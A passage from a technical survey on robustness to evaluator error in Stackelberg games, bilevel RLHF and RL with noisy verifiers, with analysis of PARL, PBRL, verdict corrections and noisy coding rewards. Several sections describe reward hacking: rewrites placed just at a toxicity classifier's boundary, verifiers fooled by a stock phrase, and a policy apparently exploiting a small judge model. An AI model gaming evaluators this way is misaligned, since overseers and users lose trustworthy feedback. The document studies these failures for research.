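The proof starts from a problem known to be hard, which is to decide whether k sets from a given list of three-item sets can cover 3k items exactly once each. It then constructs a game in which each leader action stands for a set. The leader can secure a payoff of 1/k if such a cover exists and only about half as much otherwise, so anyone who could compute a good robust commitment could also solve the covering problem.

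The problem is hard when there are many responses and the tolerance δ is large compared with the inducibility gap Δ. With few responses, one can check every set of them. If δ is well below Δ, the mixture from the proof above takes little computation to find and comes within δ/Δ of the optimum.

The leader may also have to learn the payoffs by trial. Gan and colleagues assume that it can try any pair of actions and observe both players' payoffs with random noise. Their method tries each pair many times, averages the results and solves the estimated game with a slightly higher tolerance. By their formula, estimating the example's payoffs to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 25,000 trials of each of the four pairs. The leader then solves for δ = 0.12 instead of 0.1 and is sure of at least 0.41, compared with 0.45 if it had known the payoffs.

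No method can do much better in general. In some games, the leader still falls short by an amount proportional to 1/√N after N trials. If δ is at least as large as Δ, there are games in which any method has at least a one-in-three chance of falling short by 0.5, however many trials it runs.

### Wrong payoffs and unclear commitments

The follower can also surprise a leader that has the follower's payoffs slightly wrong. Balachander, Guha and Raskin (2020), in *Fragility and Robustness in Mean-payoff Adversarial Stackelberg Games*, study games that go on forever, in which players care about their long-run average payoff. In their example, the leader expects 10 from going left and 8 from going right. But if its figures can be off by up to 0.6, the follower may really get 9.45 from the response the leader wants on the left and 9.55 from one that gives the leader nothing. Going right still gives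 the leader at least 7.4.

A leader who prepares for follower responses up to 2δ below the best is provably also protected against payoff errors of up to δ, apart from a loss of at most δ. The factor of 2 is needed because one payoff may be overestimated by δ while another is underestimated by δ.

Even when small payoff errors can't change the follower's best choice, a slightly wrong response can hurt the leader a lot, because in a long game the follower can make a harmful choice in only some of the rounds. Suppose one option gives the leader 100 and the follower 2 per round, and another gives both nothing. Errors below 1 in each payoff can't make the second option better for the follower. But a follower that accepts an average loss of 0.2 per round can choose it in a tenth of the rounds, which lowers the leader's average payoff by 10 per round.

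Zero-sum games are much safer. A payoff error of δ costs the leader at most δ, and a suboptimal response can only help it.

The follower may also not see the leader's commitment clearly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in observing the leader's move eliminates the advantage of moving first. In equilibrium the follower already expects a particular move, so it attributes any contrary observation to noise, and the leader can't influence it by moving differently. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that this result depends on considering only pure equilibria. Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium, which is close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. When Huck and Müller (1998) had people play similar games, experienced players' behaviour didn't support Bagwell's prediction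 and gave some support to the mixed equilibrium.

*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) assumes that the follower believes the leader has committed to a strategy but has to estimate that strategy from a limited number of past moves. In the example game, such a follower chooses L if it has seen T more often than B. The table shows the leader's average payoff.

| Moves the follower has seen | Leader commits to x = 0.5 | x = 0.55 | x = 0.6 |
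|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 101 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 1,001 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

At x = 0.5, more observations never help, because B is in the majority half the time. Muthukumar and Sahai prove that in most non-zero-sum games, a mixed Stackelberg commitment is vulnerable to even an infinitesimal observation error. They again move the commitment slightly away from the point of indifference, by less as the follower sees more moves. By contrast, in the zero-sum model in *Leveraging Noisy Observations in Zero-Sum Games* (Athanasakos and Perlaza, 2024), the leader does at least as well when the follower sees its actual move through noise as when the follower sees it perfectly.

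### A language model facing a classifier

A similar cliff can appear in language-model training. If training rewards a model for changing a toxic sentence as little as possible while still passing the classifier, the best rewrite lies right at the classifier's boundary, like the best toll. A small error in the boundary's position can then turn that rewrite into a false pass. One remedy, similar to choosing x = 0.55, is to pass a rewrite only if its score clears the boundary by a margin, though this causes more false fails. SRO doesn't explicitly reward small changes, so it should be less likely to produce rewrites right at the boundary.

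The theory's tolerance δ doesn't fit SRO either, because it measures how much the follower loses by its own standards, and a frozen SVM has no preferences. One could assign the SVM a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, but then every error would have size 1. A tolerance of 1 or less would allow no errors, and a higher one would allow any verdict on any sentence. Using the SVM's distance from its boundary as the payoff would make some errors small, but failing a harmless sentence because it contains the word "gay" may still be a large error.

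The theory also doesn't explain why SRO's J fell so sharply when 10% of verdicts were overridden at random. If the follower in the example game chose R at random 10% of the time and L otherwise, the leader's payoff at x = 1/2 would fall only from 0.5 to 0.45. The sharp drop in the theory comes from errors that occur where the follower is almost indifferent, but the overrides were made regardless of how close a verdict was.

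In the example game, a wrong response lowers the leader's own payoff. SRO, however, scores its leader only on the verdict, so a false pass counts as a success, and only the people who wanted a polite sentence are worse off.

The result about pure and mixed commitments doesn't apply either. A language model samples its outputs at random, but the classifier receives each finished sentence and not the probabilities behind it, so unpredictability doesn't help the model. The theorem also assumes a finite list of actions, whereas the model's weights vary continuously.

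The number of options is less of a problem for the follower, a classifier with only two verdicts, than for the leader. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token outputs, so nobody can try each one thousands of times. The model has to generalise from the few it has tried, and the sampling guarantees don't cover that. The guarantees also assume that noise averages out over repeated trials, but a frozen classifier makes the same mistake every time it sees the same sentence.

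The theory fits better when the language model is the follower and the leader designs its reward, as in the work of Chakraborty and colleagues. Training rarely finds the exact best response to a reward, so the model may settle on one that scores slightly lower. If two behaviours earn almost the same reward but people strongly prefer one of them, a designer who counts on getting the preferred behaviour is in the same position as the leader at x = 1/2. Widening the reward gap between the two behaviours would make the outcome safer.

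## Evaluator error when both levels are trained

SRO's screener stayed fixed while the language model learned. In bilevel RLHF, the evaluator and the policy both keep learning. The leader fits a reward model to human labels, and the follower trains a policy on that reward. Chakraborty and colleagues tested their bilevel method, PARL, on simulated robots, where the learned behaviour can be checked against a known true reward.

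### How the policy changes the data

Suppose people compare short clips of a robot arm that should open a door. At first the arm flails and sometimes touches the handle, and people prefer the clips where it does. The reward model learns that touching the handle is good. A policy trained on this reward may then grip the handle and never pull. The new clips all show a gripped handle, and the reward model has learned nothing that helps rank them.

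A reward fitted once and frozen ignores the new clips. Ordinary RLHF can collect labels for them and refit the reward, but it still ignores the fact that the reward determines which clips the policy will produce next. PARL takes this into account. Write x for the reward model's parameters, y for the policy's, and ℓ_x(τ₀, τ₁) for the reward model's loss on a labelled pair of clips, which is low if it predicted the label with confidence. The problem is then

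$$\min_x\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau_0, \tau_1 \sim \pi_{y^*(x)}}\big[\ell_x(\tau_0, \tau_1)\big] \quad \text{where} \quad y^*(x) \in \arg\max_y V(x, y)$$

and V(x, y) is the total reward that policy y can expect under reward x. Changing x changes both the loss on each pair and the probability ρ_x(τ₀, τ₁) that the trained policy produces that pair. The gradient therefore has two terms:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_x \ell_x\big]}_{\text{fitting term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_x\, \nabla_x \log \rho_x\big]}_{\text{data term}}$$

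Refitting the reward on fresh clips uses only the fitting term. (Gauthier and colleagues' parameter-steering gradient is the counterpart of the data term in a game with the roles reversed.)

The data term can also push training in an unwanted direction, because the outer loss measures how well the reward model predicts labels rather than how well the robot behaves. Suppose each clip shows either a success or a failure. People always prefer a success to a failure, and they choose at random with equal probability if both clips end the same way. Suppose also that the policy chooses each behaviour with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, as in RL with an entropy bonus.

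| Reward for success minus reward for failure | Policy succeeds | Pairs with different outcomes | Outer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1.2 | 77% | 36% | 0.54 |
| 3 | 95% | 9% | 0.63 |
| 5 | 99% | 1% | 0.68 |

With a fixed set of pairs, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so ordinary fitting pushes the policy towards 100% success. But the bilevel loss is lowest when the policy succeeds only 77% of the time, because a policy that always succeeds produces only pairs whose labels are random. Making the policy follow the reward more strictly raises that rate to only about 82%. This example is much simpler than a robot task, but it shows that a correct hypergradient can lead away from good behaviour even when every label is right.

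### PARL's experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues compared PARL with PEBBLE, an earlier method that also refits its reward during training, and with a version of PEBBLE that adds SURF, a technique for using unlabelled clips. The main comparison covered a two-legged walker and a robot arm that had to open a door or press a button. They measured the true reward, averaged over five runs per method. PARL scored nearly as well as a policy trained directly on the true reward and needed up to 63% fewer samples than the baselines. After 500,000 steps in the door task, the arm trained with PARL opened the door, while the one trained with PEBBLE got stuck.

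Since PEBBLE also refits its reward, the comparison provides little evidence about frozen rewards. It mostly concerns the additional gradient term, which PARL's implementation computes with first-order approximations instead of exact second derivatives. SURF could probably have done better if Chakraborty and colleagues had not limited how much additional data it could use.

All the labels came from simulated teachers. A teacher prefers the better clip with probability σ(βd), where d is the difference in true reward and β sets how reliable the teacher is. At β = 1, the teacher gets 27% of pairs wrong if d = 1 and 0.7% if d = 5, so most mistakes are on clips of similar quality. Some teachers are short-sighted and give more weight to the end of a clip, which is a systematic error. But Chakraborty and colleagues don't compare different rates or kinds of mistake, so the 63% doesn't show how much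 evaluator error PARL can tolerate.

### Deriving the hypergradient

The data term requires knowing how the trained policy responds to a change in the reward. The implicit function theorem gives the answer without retraining the policy for every possible change. In the general notation, F is the outer objective and g the inner one, which in PARL is −V. At the follower's optimum, the slope of g in y is zero:

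$$\partial_y g(x, y^*(x)) = 0$$

This holds for every x, so the left-hand side doesn't change as x changes. Differentiating it with respect to x gives

$$\partial^2_{xy} g + \frac{dy^*}{dx}\, \partial^2_{yy} g = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{dy^*}{dx} = -\,\partial^2_{xy} g\, \big[\partial^2_{yy} g\big]^{-1}$$

and the chain rule then gives the hypergradient:

$$\frac{dF}{dx} = \partial_x F - \partial^2_{xy} g\, \big[\partial^2_{yy} g\big]^{-1}\, \partial_y F$$

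The last column of the table below uses a small example in which each player chooses one number, with g = (μ/2)y² − xy and F = (y − 1)²/2 + 0.05x². The follower's best response is y = x/μ. The leader's objective F penalizes y for being far from 1 and adds a small penalty for large x.

| Term | Meaning in PARL | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ∂ₓF, the direct effect | How changing the reward model alters its fit to the current pairs | 0.1x |
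| ∂²ₓᵧg, the cross derivative | How changing the reward alters the policy's training gradient | −1 |
| ∂²ᵧᵧg, the inner curvature | How fast that training gradient changes as the policy moves | μ |
| ∂ᵧF, the outer slope | How changing the policy alters the outer loss through the pairs it produces | y − 1 |

The example's hypergradient is therefore 0.1x + (y − 1)/μ. Setting it to zero gives x = μ/(1 + 0.1μ²), which is 0.91 at μ = 1 and 0.10 at μ = 0.1.

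For a policy with a billion parameters, the curvature is a matrix with 10¹⁸ entries, which is too large to invert. Methods instead solve ∂²ᵧᵧg · a = −∂ᵧF for a single vector a, called the *adjoint*. *Functional Bilevel Optimization for Machine Learning* (Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel, 2024) explains that this vector also minimises a quadratic function. Ordinary gradient methods can therefore approximate it, but the approximation adds its own error.

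Neural networks cause a further problem because many parameter settings give the same predictions. A model that multiplies its input by two weights makes the same predictions with weights 2 and 3 as with 1 and 6. The loss is flat between such settings, so the curvature matrix has no inverse and the follower has no single best parameter setting. Petrulionyte and colleagues avoid this by deriving the hypergradient for the prediction function, here "multiply by 6", and only then approximating that function and the adjoint with neural networks. This removes the flatness caused by redundant weights, but not the flatness that arises when the evaluator gives two different behaviours almost the same score.

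### Three sources of error

*Noisy outer labels* affect the loss the leader minimises. In PARL, these labels are wrong human preferences. In the example, the leader might aim for y = 0.9 instead of 1.

With a *biased inner signal*, the follower trains on something other than the reward the leader specified. PARL trains its policy with a critic, a network that predicts future reward, and the critic can consistently overestimate or underestimate that reward. Bias could also come from a frozen toxicity classifier if a designer adds its score to the reward. In the example, a constant error e in the inner signal changes the follower's response to y = (x + e)/μ.

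An *unfinished inner problem* is one where the follower stops training early. In the example, suppose the follower starts from y = 0 and takes ten gradient steps of size 0.5.

| Source of error | Error in the hypergradient | Leader's solution at μ = 1 | Leader's solution at μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Outer target of 0.9 instead of 1 | 0.1/μ | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Inner signal off by e = 0.1 | e/μ² | 0.82 | 0 |
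| Ten inner steps | −(1 − 0.5μ)¹⁰ · x/μ² | 0.91 | 0.25 |

The wrong target lowers the leader's solution by a tenth at both values of μ. The biased inner signal does the same at μ = 1, but at μ = 0.1 it reduces the solution to zero. The bias shifts the follower's solution by e/μ, and the hypergradient multiplies that shift by another 1/μ, so the resulting error is e/μ² and grows as the inner problem gets flatter. At x = 0 and μ = 0.1, the correct hypergradient is −10 and the error is +10, so they cancel and the leader does not move.

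Ten inner steps are nearly enough at μ = 1, where 0.1% of the distance to the optimum remains, but at μ = 0.1, 60% remains. The follower then seems less responsive than it is, and the leader pushes it too hard. More training removes this error but doesn't reduce e. At μ = 0.1, 135 steps would bring the follower as close to the optimum as ten steps do at μ = 1.

The biased solution can do harm if the follower is later trained on the correct signal. At μ = 0.1, if the follower always receives the biased signal, x = 0 gives y = 1 and a loss of exactly 0, so the leader has adapted perfectly. After a switch to the correct signal, x = 0 gives y = 0 and a loss of 0.5, about a thousand times the 0.0005 that the correct x would have achieved. At μ = 1, the loss after the same switch is 0.050, only slightly more than the 0.045 from the correct x. A reward tuned alongside a lenient toxicity classifier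 could fail this way if a stricter classifier later replaces the lenient one.

If e is random with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, its average effect on the example's hypergradient is zero, because e enters the formula linearly. Flatness still increases the number of samples needed to average out the noise. The hypergradient's standard deviation is 0.1 at μ = 1 and 10 at μ = 0.1, so reducing it to 0.01 takes 100 samples in the first case and a million in the second. If F weren't quadratic, even zero-mean noise in the response could shift the average gradient.

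### Flatness in reinforcement learning

In RL, a natural counterpart to μ is the temperature τ, which sets the size of the bonus that many algorithms add for random behaviour. *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity* (Yang, Gao and Yuan, 2025) derives how the best policy responds to the reward when this bonus is included. The response contains a factor of 1/τ, so at a low temperature, small differences in reward have a large effect on behaviour.

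Suppose a polite answer deserves 0.2 more reward than a rude one, but the evaluator scores it 0.3 too low, so it gets 0.1 less. This error lowers the policy's share of polite answers from 55% to 48% at τ = 1, and from 98% to 12% at τ = 0.05. The lower temperature therefore gives a better policy when the evaluator is right, but a much worse one when it reverses the ranking. Errors that don't change the ranking do little harm at low temperature. If the evaluator scored the polite answer only 0.05 too low, 95% of answers would still be polite at τ = 0.05.

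Chakraborty and colleagues' convergence proof for PARL excludes very flat inner problems by assumption. It requires the inner curvature to stay away from zero and the value function to satisfy the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*, which means the slope can be small only when the policy is close to optimal. They argue that common types of policy meet this condition. Yang and colleagues object that it has been established only in a non-uniform version, in which the constant can vary between policies and get arbitrarily small. Shen and colleagues raise a similar objection to relying on such conditions. If the objection is right, PARL's theory fails in the flat problems where errors matter most, although the algorithm may still work in practice.

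### Penalty methods

Shen and colleagues avoid differentiating the follower's best response. Their method, PBRL, trains x and y together and adds a penalty for any reward that the follower fails to earn:

$$\min_{x, y}\ F(x, y) + \lambda\, \Big[\max_{y'} V(x, y') - V(x, y)\Big]$$

The bracket is zero if the policy is optimal for the current reward and positive otherwise. A larger λ forces the policy closer to the optimum. In the numerical example at μ = 1, the penalised problem gives x = 0.83 for λ = 1 and 0.90 for λ = 10, compared with the exact value of 0.91.

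At each step, the algorithm trains a second policy that is nearly optimal for the current reward. To update x, it compares how a change in the reward model would affect the reward earned by this policy and by the policy y. It doesn't need second derivatives or the inverse of the curvature.

The second policy is never exactly optimal, so the penalty's gradient contains an error. Shen and colleagues assume that 20λ² times the average squared error stays below a tolerance, apart from an allowance for how far the parameters move. This tolerance remains as an error term in their convergence theorem. At λ = 10, the squared error must stay below 1/2,000 of the tolerance, and at λ = 100, below 1/200,000. A strict penalty therefore needs a very accurate second policy. The number of inner steps grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy, but the number of outer steps grows in proportion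 to λ.

Flatness also arises, in another form, with a variant called the Bellman penalty. Shen and colleagues prove that a policy whose penalty is within ε of the optimum is at most √(ε/τ) from the best policy. For ε = 0.001, that bound is 0.03 at τ = 1 but 0.32 at τ = 0.01.

Penalties don't help against a biased inner signal, because a larger λ only makes the follower track the wrong signal more exactly. In the numerical example with e = 0.1, the solution at μ = 1 approaches 0.82 as λ grows, and at μ = 0.1 it is zero for every λ.

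In tests on three Atari games with labels based on the true game score, PBRL scored higher than ordinary RLHF on BeamRider and Ms. Pac-Man. On Seaquest, it reached a similar score with more stable training. The labels contained no mistakes, so these results also provide no evidence about evaluator error.

### Learning from an approximate response

A follower may also have to satisfy a constraint, such as keeping toxicity below a limit while being as helpful as possible. Constraints make hypergradients harder to compute because the follower's response can change abruptly when a limit starts or stops binding. In *On the Nature of Regularity Assumptions in Bilevel Optimization*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2026) construct problems in which such failures persist under any sufficiently small change to the problem, and show that the usual formulas become unreliable throughout a neighbourhood of each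 failure.

*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) replaces the follower's exact best response with the policy returned by a fixed training algorithm. The outer objective is the expected loss of that policy. Under the paper's assumptions, this objective is smooth even if the exact best response is discontinuous.

To get its gradient, they replace every reward in the follower's training with a random one. A reward a between −A and A becomes 2A with probability 1/2 + a/(4A) and −2A otherwise. If A = 1, a reward of 0.5 becomes +2 with probability 62.5% and −2 with probability 37.5%, so its average is still 0.5. If the leader raises the reward to 0.6, the probability of +2 rises to 65%. They do the same with the constraint values. The leader's choice then affects the follower's training only through known probabilities.

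After each training run, the algorithm compares the outer loss of the returned policy with that of the starting policy. It then shifts x to make the random rewards of a successful run more likely and those of an unsuccessful run less likely. The average of these shifts is exactly the gradient of the new objective, so the algorithm doesn't need to differentiate through the training run. However, the updates have high variance because each one depends on every random reward in the run.

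Let δ be the accuracy of the follower's response and ε the bound on the expected squared outer gradient. Saxena and Aggarwal prove that the number of interactions with the environment grows, up to logarithmic factors, as

$$\delta^{-6}\, \varepsilon^{-2}$$

or as ε⁻⁸ if δ = ε. Halving both then multiplies the cost by 256. Each of three effects contributes a factor of δ⁻². A more accurate response takes a longer training run, a longer run makes the outer objective less smooth, and it also makes the gradient estimate noisier. This is an upper bound on the cost of their method, and they don't claim that a better method couldn't do with less. For comparison, Yang and colleagues prove a rate of about ε⁻³·⁵ for a stochastic method without constraints and with a finite number of states and actions. The assumptions differ too much for a direct comparison, but an exponent of 8 makes high accuracy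 impractical.

If the policy network can't represent the updates the algorithm needs, an error of √ε_bias also remains however long the follower trains. With ε_bias = 0.01, that error is about 0.1. Despite its name, ε_bias measures a limitation of the policy, not bias in the evaluator.

### What the guarantees cover

| Method | Follower that stops early | Zero-mean sampling noise | Biased evaluator |
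|---|---|---|---|
| PARL | Covered, and the error shrinks with more inner steps | Not covered, because the proof assumes exact gradients | Not covered |
| PBRL | Covered, with a leftover error | Not treated separately | A small bias in the follower's reward fits the assumption, but its effect remains |
| Yang and colleagues' stochastic method | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Saxena and Aggarwal's method | Covered down to the floor | Covered | Not covered |

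The guarantees for the two stochastic methods cover only noise that averages out. Saxena and Aggarwal explicitly assume that the outer gradient estimates are correct on average. Their random rewards have the same mean as the originals, so if an evaluator scores polite answers 0.3 too low, the random rewards are also 0.3 too low on average. Taking more samples then makes the gradient estimate more precise without correcting this error.

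PBRL's theorem is a partial exception, because it limits the size of the error in the penalty's gradient whatever the cause, which could be a policy trained on a slightly wrong reward. But the theorem treats the outer gradient as exact, so it doesn't cover wrong human labels. Petrulionyte and colleagues also allow for errors that don't average out, by analysing their method as biased stochastic gradient descent, but the bias they consider comes from approximating the follower and the adjoint. Ren and colleagues reweight noisy examples, which addresses wrong labels more directly but depends on a trusted set.

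A useful guarantee for a biased evaluator would need an upper limit on the bias and a lower limit on the inner curvature. In the numerical example, if e is at most 0.05 and μ is at least 0.5, the hypergradient error is at most 0.2. A designer can raise the curvature by choosing a higher temperature, but the policy then follows a good reward less closely. Limiting the bias is harder because the policy keeps producing new kinds of output. PARL collects fresh labels on those outputs, but the labels still reflect any bias the labellers share.

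## Correcting for known error rates, and why some training tolerates noise

Someone who knows how often an evaluator makes each kind of mistake can correct for the mistakes on average, and training sometimes goes well even without the correction. Most of the evidence comes from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. On a maths problem, for example, a *verifier* compares the model's final result with the known answer and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. This setup resembles SRO with a frozen evaluator and a binary verdict. In one set of coding experiments, reversing a fifth of the verdicts hardly lowered the model's score.

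Verifiers also make mistakes. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives the example of two equal expressions, 1/e² − 1/6 and (6 − e²)/(6e²). A verifier that compares them character by character marks the answer wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which more than 38% of the answers that a rule-based verifier marked wrong were correct. Language models used as verifiers tend instead to pass wrong answers. Some, including GPT-4o, passed 35 to 67% of wrong answers that began with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

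### What a noisy verdict is worth on average

Let v be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let ṽ be the verifier's verdict. A wrong answer passes with probability p₀ (a false pass), and a right answer fails with probability p₁ (a false fail). The average verdict is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde v \mid v] = (1-p_1)\,v + p_0\,(1-v) = p_0 + (1-p_0-p_1)\,v$$

With p₀ = 0.1 and p₁ = 0.2, a right answer gets an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.1. The noise shrinks the gap from 1 to 0.7, but right answers still get more reward.

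A policy gradient multiplies each answer's reward by ∇ log π(y|x), the direction that makes the answer more likely. Averaged over the answers the model writes, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde v\,\nabla \log \pi] = p_0\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi]}_{=\,0} + (1-p_0-p_1)\,\mathbb{E}[v\,\nabla \log \pi]$$

The underbraced term is zero because, as with SRO's rewrites, adding the same reward to every answer doesn't change the gradient on average. The noisy gradient therefore points in the same direction as the clean one, with its length multiplied by 1 − p₀ − p₁. Most methods also subtract a baseline, such as the average reward of several answers to the same problem, which removes much of the constant p₀ from each step.

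SRO's relaxation at rate r corresponds to p₀ = r and p₁ = 0, and overkill at rate r corresponds to p₀ = 0 and p₁ = r. Both give a factor of 1 − r, as in the earlier calculation for SRO.

### Where the argument breaks down

The two rates have to sum to less than 1. A verifier with p₀ = 0.6 and p₁ = 0.4 passes right and wrong answers equally often, so the average gradient is zero. If the sum exceeds 1, the model learns to give wrong answers.

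The derivation also assumes that the error rates are the same for all answers. Suppose a verifier passes 60% of wrong answers that contain a stock phrase and fails 45% of right answers in an unusual format. Those wrong answers then get an average reward of 0.60 and those right answers 0.55, so training favours the wrong ones. More samples don't help, as with toxicity classifiers that react to particular words.

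Even purely random errors need many samples to average out, especially on hard problems. The table uses p₀ = 0.1 and p₁ = 0.2, and assumes that ∇ log π is about the same size for all answers.

| Share of answers that are right | Share of passes that are false | Samples needed, relative to a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 2 times |
| 10% | 53% | 3 times |
| 1% | 93% | 20 times |

Normalisation can make this worse. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a popular algorithm, has the model write a group of answers to each problem. It calculates each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The advantage determines how much more or less likely training makes the answer. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong. A perfect verifier would fail them all, and the group would have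 no effect on training. With p₀ = 0.1, there is a 57% chance that at least one passes. If exactly one does, its advantage is about +2.6, and the others get about −0.4 each. A single right answer among seven wrong ones would also get +2.6, so training reinforces the mistake as strongly as it would a real success. These updates cancel on average, since any of the eight could have been the one to pass, but they add a lot of noise.

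### Backward and forward corrections

Cai and colleagues propose two corrections for known error rates. The *backward correction* solves the formula for the average verdict for v:

$$\hat v = \frac{\tilde v - p_0}{1-p_0-p_1}$$

On average, this equals the true verdict. The *forward correction* gives each pass a weight of p₁ and each fail a weight of p₁ − 1, which requires only the false-fail rate. At p₀ = 0.1 and p₁ = 0.2, the values are:

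| | Raw verdict | Backward correction | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a pass | 1 | 1.29 | 0.2 |
| Value of a fail | 0 | −0.14 | −0.8 |
| Average for a right answer | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Average for a wrong answer | 0.1 | 0 | −0.7 |

With the forward correction, the average training signal for right answers is zero, and the model learns by making wrong answers less likely. The backward correction becomes unstable when the error rates add up to nearly 1. If they sum to 0.9, it multiplies the difference in reward between a pass and a fail by ten.

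Both corrections only rescale the verdict and add a constant, so neither changes the direction of the average gradient. But the backward correction restores the gradient's magnitude, which matters if training also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Noise weakens the reward but not that penalty, so a model trained without this correction stays closer to its starting point than intended.

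GRPO's normalisation removes any added constant and any rescaling, so it would cancel both corrections. Cai and colleagues point this out and omit the normalisation from their corrected runs. Those runs therefore differ from ordinary GRPO in both the correction and the lack of normalisation. A run with raw verdicts and no normalisation would show how much of any improvement comes from the correction.

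### Estimating false fails through appeals

The forward correction needs an estimate of p₁. Cai and colleagues obtain it by sending a random tenth of the failed answers to TinyV, a small language model trained to recognise correct answers that rules reject. If TinyV overturns n of these fails, they estimate that there are n/0.1 false fails in total. Assuming that the rule-based verifier makes no false passes, the estimate is

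$$\hat p_1 = \frac{n/0.1}{n/0.1 + \text{number of passes}}$$

and they smooth it over successive training steps.

Their statistics for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B imply a surprisingly high false-fail rate of 78%. Appeals covered 9.3% of all answers, so about 93 in every 100 answers must have failed. TinyV overturned 27% of the appeals, which corresponds to about 26 false fails for every 7 passes. The 78% is an average over the whole run and assumes TinyV was right. If TinyV wrongly overturned one in five of the deserved fails, the true rate would be about 55%.

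The next table shows the average percentage of problems solved per attempt on six maths benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based verifier | Language model as verifier | Rules with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
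| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The rule-based verifier improved every model without any correction, and the correction added another 1.4 to 2.4 points. When success was measured as solving a problem at least once in eight attempts, the correction helped only two of the four models. Overturning false fails without the forward correction lowered the score of three models, which would be odd if false fails were the main problem. TinyV may have introduced false passes, or the corrected runs may have scored higher because they omitted the normalisation.

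### Noise that does serious harm

Cai and colleagues also added errors deliberately. In one test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of right answers in safe formats and 45% of right answers in risky formats, such as those missing the required box. The text of an answer determined whether the verifier misjudged it, so the same answer to the same problem always got the same result.

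Ordinary GRPO lowered the model's score from 20.3 to 17.6, while the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9. The missing normalisation seems a more likely reason for the gap of about 14 points than the average verdicts. A right answer in a risky format still earned 0.55 on average, compared with 0.20 for a wrong answer, so even the uncorrected model should have improved. The corrections also used the same values for every format, so they couldn't remove the dependence on format.

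Noise in the maths verdicts also damaged other skills. When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained on noisy verdicts without correction, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. It stayed at 73.9% with clean verdicts and within half a point of that with either correction. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, uncorrected noise lowered its accuracy from 60.7% to 50.0%.

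### Coding experiments with milder effects

Plesner and colleagues trained models on 374 short Python problems and tested them on another 90. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the share a program passes. In their main experiment, Qwen3 8B wrote 16 programs per problem, and with probability p they reversed every test result for the whole group. The scores below average two late checkpoints over three to six runs and were always measured with correct tests.

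| Share of groups reversed | Score | Change from clean training, in points | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.890 | – | – |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The untrained model scored 0.487, so training with 30% of groups reversed still achieved about 95% of the normal improvement. The intervals allow for somewhat larger losses, and Plesner and colleagues don't claim a general threshold.

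Reversing a whole group is a gentle kind of noise. All the advantages in the group change sign, so the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the clean one. And if all 16 programs fail every test, reversal makes them all pass, which still gives the model no reason to prefer one to another. It never singles out one bad program for praise, as a false pass in GRPO can. (The experiment also had a penalty for answers without a code block, which the noise never affected, so the models always had some correct feedback.)

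Errors that affected programs separately did more damage at the same 10% rate. The table shows the final scores of two models, each based on one to six runs.

| What each error reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All tests for the whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests for one program | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test for one program | 0.852 | 0.864 |

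SRO's overrides most resemble the errors that reverse all test results for one program. Those errors caused a loss of 2 to 5 points, compared with a loss of 28 to 36 points of J in SRO.

Another experiment, with only one or two runs per setting, used separate random draws for false passes and false fails, each applied to the whole group. With both rates at 50%, the best score was 0.781, compared with 0.599 when a single draw per group reversed the verdicts in half the groups. The test results contain no information on average in either case, but separate draws give all 16 programs the same verdict half the time, so those groups have no effect on training instead of a reversed one. This fits the finding that missing verdicts did less harm than wrong ones in SRO.

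Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether a program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 0.704 and fell to 0.652, even as the scores the judge gave it kept rising. The policy may have learned to write programs that the small judge overrates, but one run per judge is too few to tell which property of the judge caused the decline.

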